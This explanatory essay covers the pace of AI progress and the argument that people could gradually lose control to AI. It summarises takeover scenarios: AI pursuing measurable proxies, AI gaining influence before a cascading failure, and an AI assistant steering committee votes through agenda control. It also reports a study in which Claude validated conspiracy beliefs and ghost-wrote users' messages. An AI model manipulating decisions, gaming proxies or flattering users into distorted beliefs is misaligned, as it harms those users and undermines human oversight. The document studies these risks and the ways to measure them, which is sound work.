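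A shifting baseline may explain some of this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl remark in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become minor mentions in product updates, which makes the rate of growth hard to judge. But forecasters had the old test scores, so they did not need to rely on memory. Todd blames extrapolation instead. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would fall partway back to the older trend. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

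Small errors of this kind grow over long periods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and divided the distance to that level by the rate of growth. Many of its assumptions held up, but its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Assuming half the true growth rate in such a calculation doubles the predicted wait, for example from 15 years to 30.

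Specialists who measured progress more closely also underestimated it. METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had carefully tracked the doubling times, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much time each pace leaves

If organisations set the pace of change, as they did with electricity, governments can watch what happens to early adopters and change the rules as they learn. A bad arrangement can still become entrenched as people get used to it, but there would be decades to notice it.

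If whole occupations change when AI becomes cheaper than people, the change can happen too quickly for a new law or retraining scheme, though it may be predictable. The insurers' regulator could have plotted the cost of handling a claim with AI against the cost of using a clerk and seen two years ahead that the lines would cross. Employment figures would not have helped, because they show no change until the lines cross. Help for the clerks would have to be ready by that point, since only months would remain afterwards to agree on a response and carry it out.

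An acceleration inside AI companies leaves the least time to correct course. The public can't learn from early adopters of a model that nobody outside the company has used, which is a good argument for letting evaluators such as METR see internal data. Even a well-informed legislature would struggle to keep up. If a law takes two years to draft and bring into force, and the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 210 days (METR's long-run average), the law will apply to systems that handle tasks 11 times as long as when drafting began, or 42 times as long at the 2025 rate.

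## The argument that people could lose control to AI step by step

People can amend a law that came two years too late, provided they still have some power over the government that made it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could gradually lose that power, even if no AI ever disobeys its instructions or tries to take over. They call this *gradual disempowerment*, the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. The argument has five main premises:

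1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI removes the need by doing the same things better or more cheaply.
3. Competition punishes anyone who holds back, so companies and countries replace people even when they would rather not.
4. The economy, culture and the state weaken one another's defences. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, for example, and a state that lives off those companies has less reason to restrain them.
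5. By the time people want their influence back, they no longer have the means to get it, so the loss is permanent.

People could lose control to AI without anyone wanting that result. A firm that replaces one clerk with AI barely changes the balance of power, just as one traveller who took the bus barely affected Ithaca's railway.

### Whimpers and shocks

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains an earlier version of the argument. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. AI trained by trial and error would therefore get very good at persuading Bob but wouldn't help him much in deciding how to vote. Police forces would learn to reduce complaints rather than crime, and advisers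 would only make investors believe that their money was changing something. People would fix such problems until the system became too complicated for them. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The second half of the essay describes a sudden failure. Some AI systems gain influence by making themselves useful, until society could not recover if many of them failed at once. A war or a cyberattack then sets off such a failure.

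Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI try to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence because employers and governments no longer needed them, even if every AI system did exactly as it was told.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs build up and weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. This is like the clear lake that has lost most of its resilience when a storm hits. Kasirzadeh compares it to the boiling frog, but the dried-out bullfrogs would be a better comparison because they were already weakened before the heating began.

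| Scenario | What happens | A break that people could date? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | A very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe | Yes |
| Accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken society, then a shock breaks it | Yes, at the end |
| Christiano's first half | AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | No |

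The scenarios would look different to someone watching for trouble. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a society should find it harder and harder to recover from ordinary crises. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, output could grow, crime could fall and public services could improve, so most of the usual figures would be reassuring.

### Why institutions serve people

Wages link the economy to what people need. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people get their money from work. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would produce more for other buyers, such as firms that run on AI and buy computers and electricity.

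Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while households' share of spending falls from 70 to 14 per cent. Households now spend 140, twice as much as before, and may well be pleased, though they direct a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. If competition for land and energy then triples the cost of living, the 140 buys only what 47 used to buy. Households would then be poorer than when they started, which would be *absolute* disempowerment.

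A government that lives on income tax needs productive workers, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. That reason disappears if the government lives on taxes from AI companies' profits instead. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that already live largely on something other than their citizens' work, usually oil, and argue that such governments depend less on citizens' consent. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating these forces removes that check.

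Culture is tied to people because ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems could write, select and pass on ideas that have hardly any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. However, this is a weak example of culture without people, because people did most of the spreading.

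The oil states are evidence for the premise, but there are exceptions. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a stable democracy. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work or fight. A defender of the premise can answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, that most Norwegians work and pay taxes, and that today's workers support pensions because they expect to need them. Nobody has seen a country in which almost no one was needed, which Kulveit and colleagues say makes the importance of being needed easy to overlook. It also makes that importance hard to estimate, because we can't observe how well a government would treat voters who could offer it only their votes.

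### The share that goes to workers

AI removes the need for people only when it does whole jobs, and it does not yet do all of a radiologist's job. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise early in automation but collapse before the last tasks are automated. If wages follow that pattern, good wages now are little evidence of good wages later.

Workers' share of national income should show the change most directly. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century. However, it has drifted down since about 2000, long before people used chatbots for work.

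Economists have blamed the fall in workers' share of income on older kinds of automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, so AI is only one possible cause of any further fall. AI can also lower the share without replacing anybody. If workers earn $60 of every $100 of income, and chipmakers then earn an extra $2 from the data centre boom, workers' share falls to 58.8 per cent, although no one's pay has changed. To find out whether AI is replacing workers, economists would have to check whether the share has fallen most where AI already does whole jobs.

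Even a large fall in labour's share would not show who controls the money, because profits go to people who own shares or to pension funds that hold shares for people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure the part of output due to AI as a third share, separate from labour and capital.

### The price of holding back

A company that has a person check every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Expectations add to the pressure. If students stop training as translators because they think AI will take the work, clients will soon have fewer translators to choose from and more reason to use AI.

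Within one country, a law can remove most of this pressure by requiring the same checks of every company. This is much harder between countries. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. The first restricts AI and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the second doubles its output every four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff. After ten years, the first country's economy is less than a quarter the size of the second's. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the harder companies will try to get round it. They regard such limits mainly as a way to gain time.

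Governments solved a similar problem with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. But that meant giving up a refrigerant that had substitutes, whereas with AI they might be giving up most of their growth. The premise is therefore fairly strong for countries that compete closely, and weaker for companies subject to the same laws.

Jedlička (August 2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios assume much the same rollout everywhere. The European Union protects workers and regulates markets more heavily, the Chinese Communist Party can slow or redirect an industry by decree, and the United States mostly leaves companies alone. These differences make a single worldwide outcome less likely, but the danger remains because the countries that keep people in charge could end up as the weak ones.

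### Resistance

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check. If AI takes away people's wages, for instance, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. They argue that this moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens would then depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence both politicians and public opinion. The example is also partly hopeful, since many governments did eventually restrict smoking.

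Jedlička's main criticism is that the feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people have fought back in the past. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People have also begun to resist AI, through hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and a 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did.

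Jedlička also thinks that people may react to the mere expectation of powerful AI strongly enough to change how companies develop it. He calls this a "social singularity". Forecasts of disempowerment would then help prevent disempowerment, much as Schubert's account of sleepwalk bias suggests.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the outcome depends on the strength of the resistance. If every 10 points of influence people lose cause them to lose another 11 through the links between economy, culture and state, the losses grow without limit. If protests and new laws win back 3 of those 11 points, the further loss is 8, the next is 6.4, and the total levels off at 50. If resistance wins back only half a point, the further loss is 10.5 and the total still grows without limit. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the calculation can't settle whether the scenario or the criticism is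 right.

Resistance may also weaken as it becomes more necessary. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, as in 2023, when studios could not make films without writers. According to the second premise, people would lose this kind of leverage. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was mostly short-lived, that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly, arguing mainly that governments with enough AI could predict and stop it. The criticism is therefore a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, especially while employers still need their workers. It is weaker evidence that people would win, and Jedlička himself expects that the conflict could be violent.

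### Getting control back

If people could always recover their influence, gradual disempowerment would be harmful but temporary. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each decade that a government takes away its citizens' remaining power. If the loss is permanent, the chance that it has happened is 40 per cent after one century and 92 per cent after five. If citizens instead have a 50 per cent chance of recovering their power in each decade after losing it, they will be without it only about 9 per cent of the time in the long run.

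In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain control from AI. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of organisations would be slow and expensive. MIT describes an economic model that supports the point about skills. In this model, people who learn things for themselves also add to the knowledge that everyone shares, but very accurate AI gives them less reason to learn. Moderately accurate AI does more good than harm, while very accurate AI can push shared knowledge past a tipping point.

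The most direct objection is that people could use AI to regain control. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a society could stay only partly in control for long. He argued that if AI does roughly what people intend, they will quickly use it to build better AI and to undo damage such as social media feeds designed to attract clicks. If they can no longer undo the damage, he expected them to soon lose almost everything else. He could also imagine a divided world in which AI had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI remained under human control.

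Shulman was answering Christiano, who had said that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano had also accepted that the stage he described might be short, with perhaps a year between things going wrong and an open takeover. If AI progresses as fast as recent forecasts suggest, people could lose control in small steps and still lose it completely in less than one parliamentary term.

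Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning AI would protect people from losing control, even though the machines would work for them. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost it to other people, however. If AI reliably obeys its owners, power may end up with a few of them, which would be terrible for everybody else but would not be a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues argue more strongly that owners would have to delegate too, because AI firms would work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to follow.

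Voters could use AI as well. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* proposes assistants that help people vote on hundreds of ballot questions at a time, while admitting that this depends on many "ifs" about trust. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a rule that combines many people's preferences into one decision, so that researchers can judge it by the same standards as a voting system. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. These tools would make votes more effective, but they would not make governments need their voters, so they would help only as long as governments obey the results.

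The argument for permanence also doesn't explain why a government would take away its citizens' rights. A government that no longer needs its citizens would find this easier, but it would still need a reason. The 5 per cent in the calculation above stands for the chance that some government finds one, and no one knows how large that chance is.

### A week of conversations

Most of this argument is about the future. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI affects people's judgement today, by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

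One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on whether the AI might distort a user's beliefs and whether the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. In some conversations, Claude had agreed that a user was the victim of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, it had written a user's romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them.

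| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | About 1 in 300 |

Some users sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign that anyone had made a moral judgement contrary to their own values, though that would be hard to see in a transcript. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about writing software. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severely distorted beliefs would mean about 76,000 daily cases. But *Disempowerment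 patterns in real-world AI usage*, which announced the study, says that AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, and the low rates are consistent with this.

The rates are rough estimates. Each conversation was rated on its own, without information about what the user did afterward, so more people probably acted on bad advice than the table shows. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. Other companies' models may do better or worse.

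Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in another 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumb up or down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. This may partly reflect who gives ratings. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are risky, and the other 95 are mostly complaints about mistakes. If better models halve those 95, the risky share nearly doubles, to 9.5 per cent, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. Risk also rose within personal subjects, so a shift towards them can't explain the whole increase, but the researchers could not identify its cause.

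Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to risky conversations and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They did so less often than average when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Users therefore mark a conversation down for a harm only after they notice it. This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts such preferences and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged risky answers.

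The study is good evidence that AI sometimes misleads people who welcome its answers. It provides much less evidence about the five premises, since people who let a chatbot write their love letters still have their jobs and votes. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. Before AI can compete with people on its own, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If those partnerships win business but produce work that no longer reflects the values of the people in them, the economy and culture could drift away from those values even while people still held every job. That seems possible, but the study didn't look at workplaces or at how much anyone valued the work.

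### A committee of five

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure such a drift inside organisations. Their report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A group of members is a *decisive coalition* if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever the others want. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux would track which coalitions are decisive, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

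In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats one by one.

| AI members | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

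The first replacement removes six of the ten trios in which people can decide without an AI. After the second, people can still overrule the AI members, but only if all three people agree. After the third, the AI members can decide everything if they all agree. The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so measuring only their size would show no change.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for important decisions, such as military ones. In this committee, requiring at least one person in every such coalition would allow two AI members but not three. This limit would be fixed in advance, like the self-torturer's stopping point, and easy to check.

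AI can also control the committee without a single seat, by choosing its options. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. Say that five people have to decide what to build on an empty plot:

- Two members prefer a park to a school, and a school to housing.
- Two prefer a school to housing, and housing to a park.
- One prefers housing to a park, and a park to a school.

An AI assistant has to narrow the three options to two. If it leaves out housing, the park beats the school by three votes to two. If it leaves out the park, the school beats housing by four to one. If it leaves out the school, housing beats the park by three to two. The assistant can therefore make any of the three win, even though only people vote and they all vote honestly. It has this much power because the majority's preferences are circular. If one option would beat both others, the assistant could still block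 it by leaving it out, but couldn't choose freely among all three.

Counting only the voters would show ten all-human trios throughout, so anyone using these measures has to include the assistant as part of the process. This can be difficult, because a committee may not know that its secretary used a chatbot to draw up the list, and nobody may have written down the rejected options.

Counting seats also doesn't show whether members decide independently. If the two AI members in the third row of the table are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win whenever at least one of the three people agrees with them. If each person is equally likely to agree or disagree, that happens in 88 per cent of votes. A member of a committee of five people who vote independently would be on the winning side in 69 per cent of votes.

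Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. A committee that has handed all its decisions to one program has reached this state, and so has a committee controlled by its chairman. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what share of the coalition is human. Finding that the coalition is entirely human would still not test the first premise, because an all-human parliament can govern a country that no longer needs its citizens.

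Boudreaux also recommends watching how often people overrule an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A fall in how often people overrule the AI can be a good or a bad sign. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its supervisors catch half of the errors, and so overrule it in 5 per cent of cases. If that figure later falls to 1 per cent, the AI may now be wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, with supervisors still catching half of the errors, or it may be wrong as often as before, with supervisors catching only one error in ten. An office could find out which by inserting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the supervisors approve.
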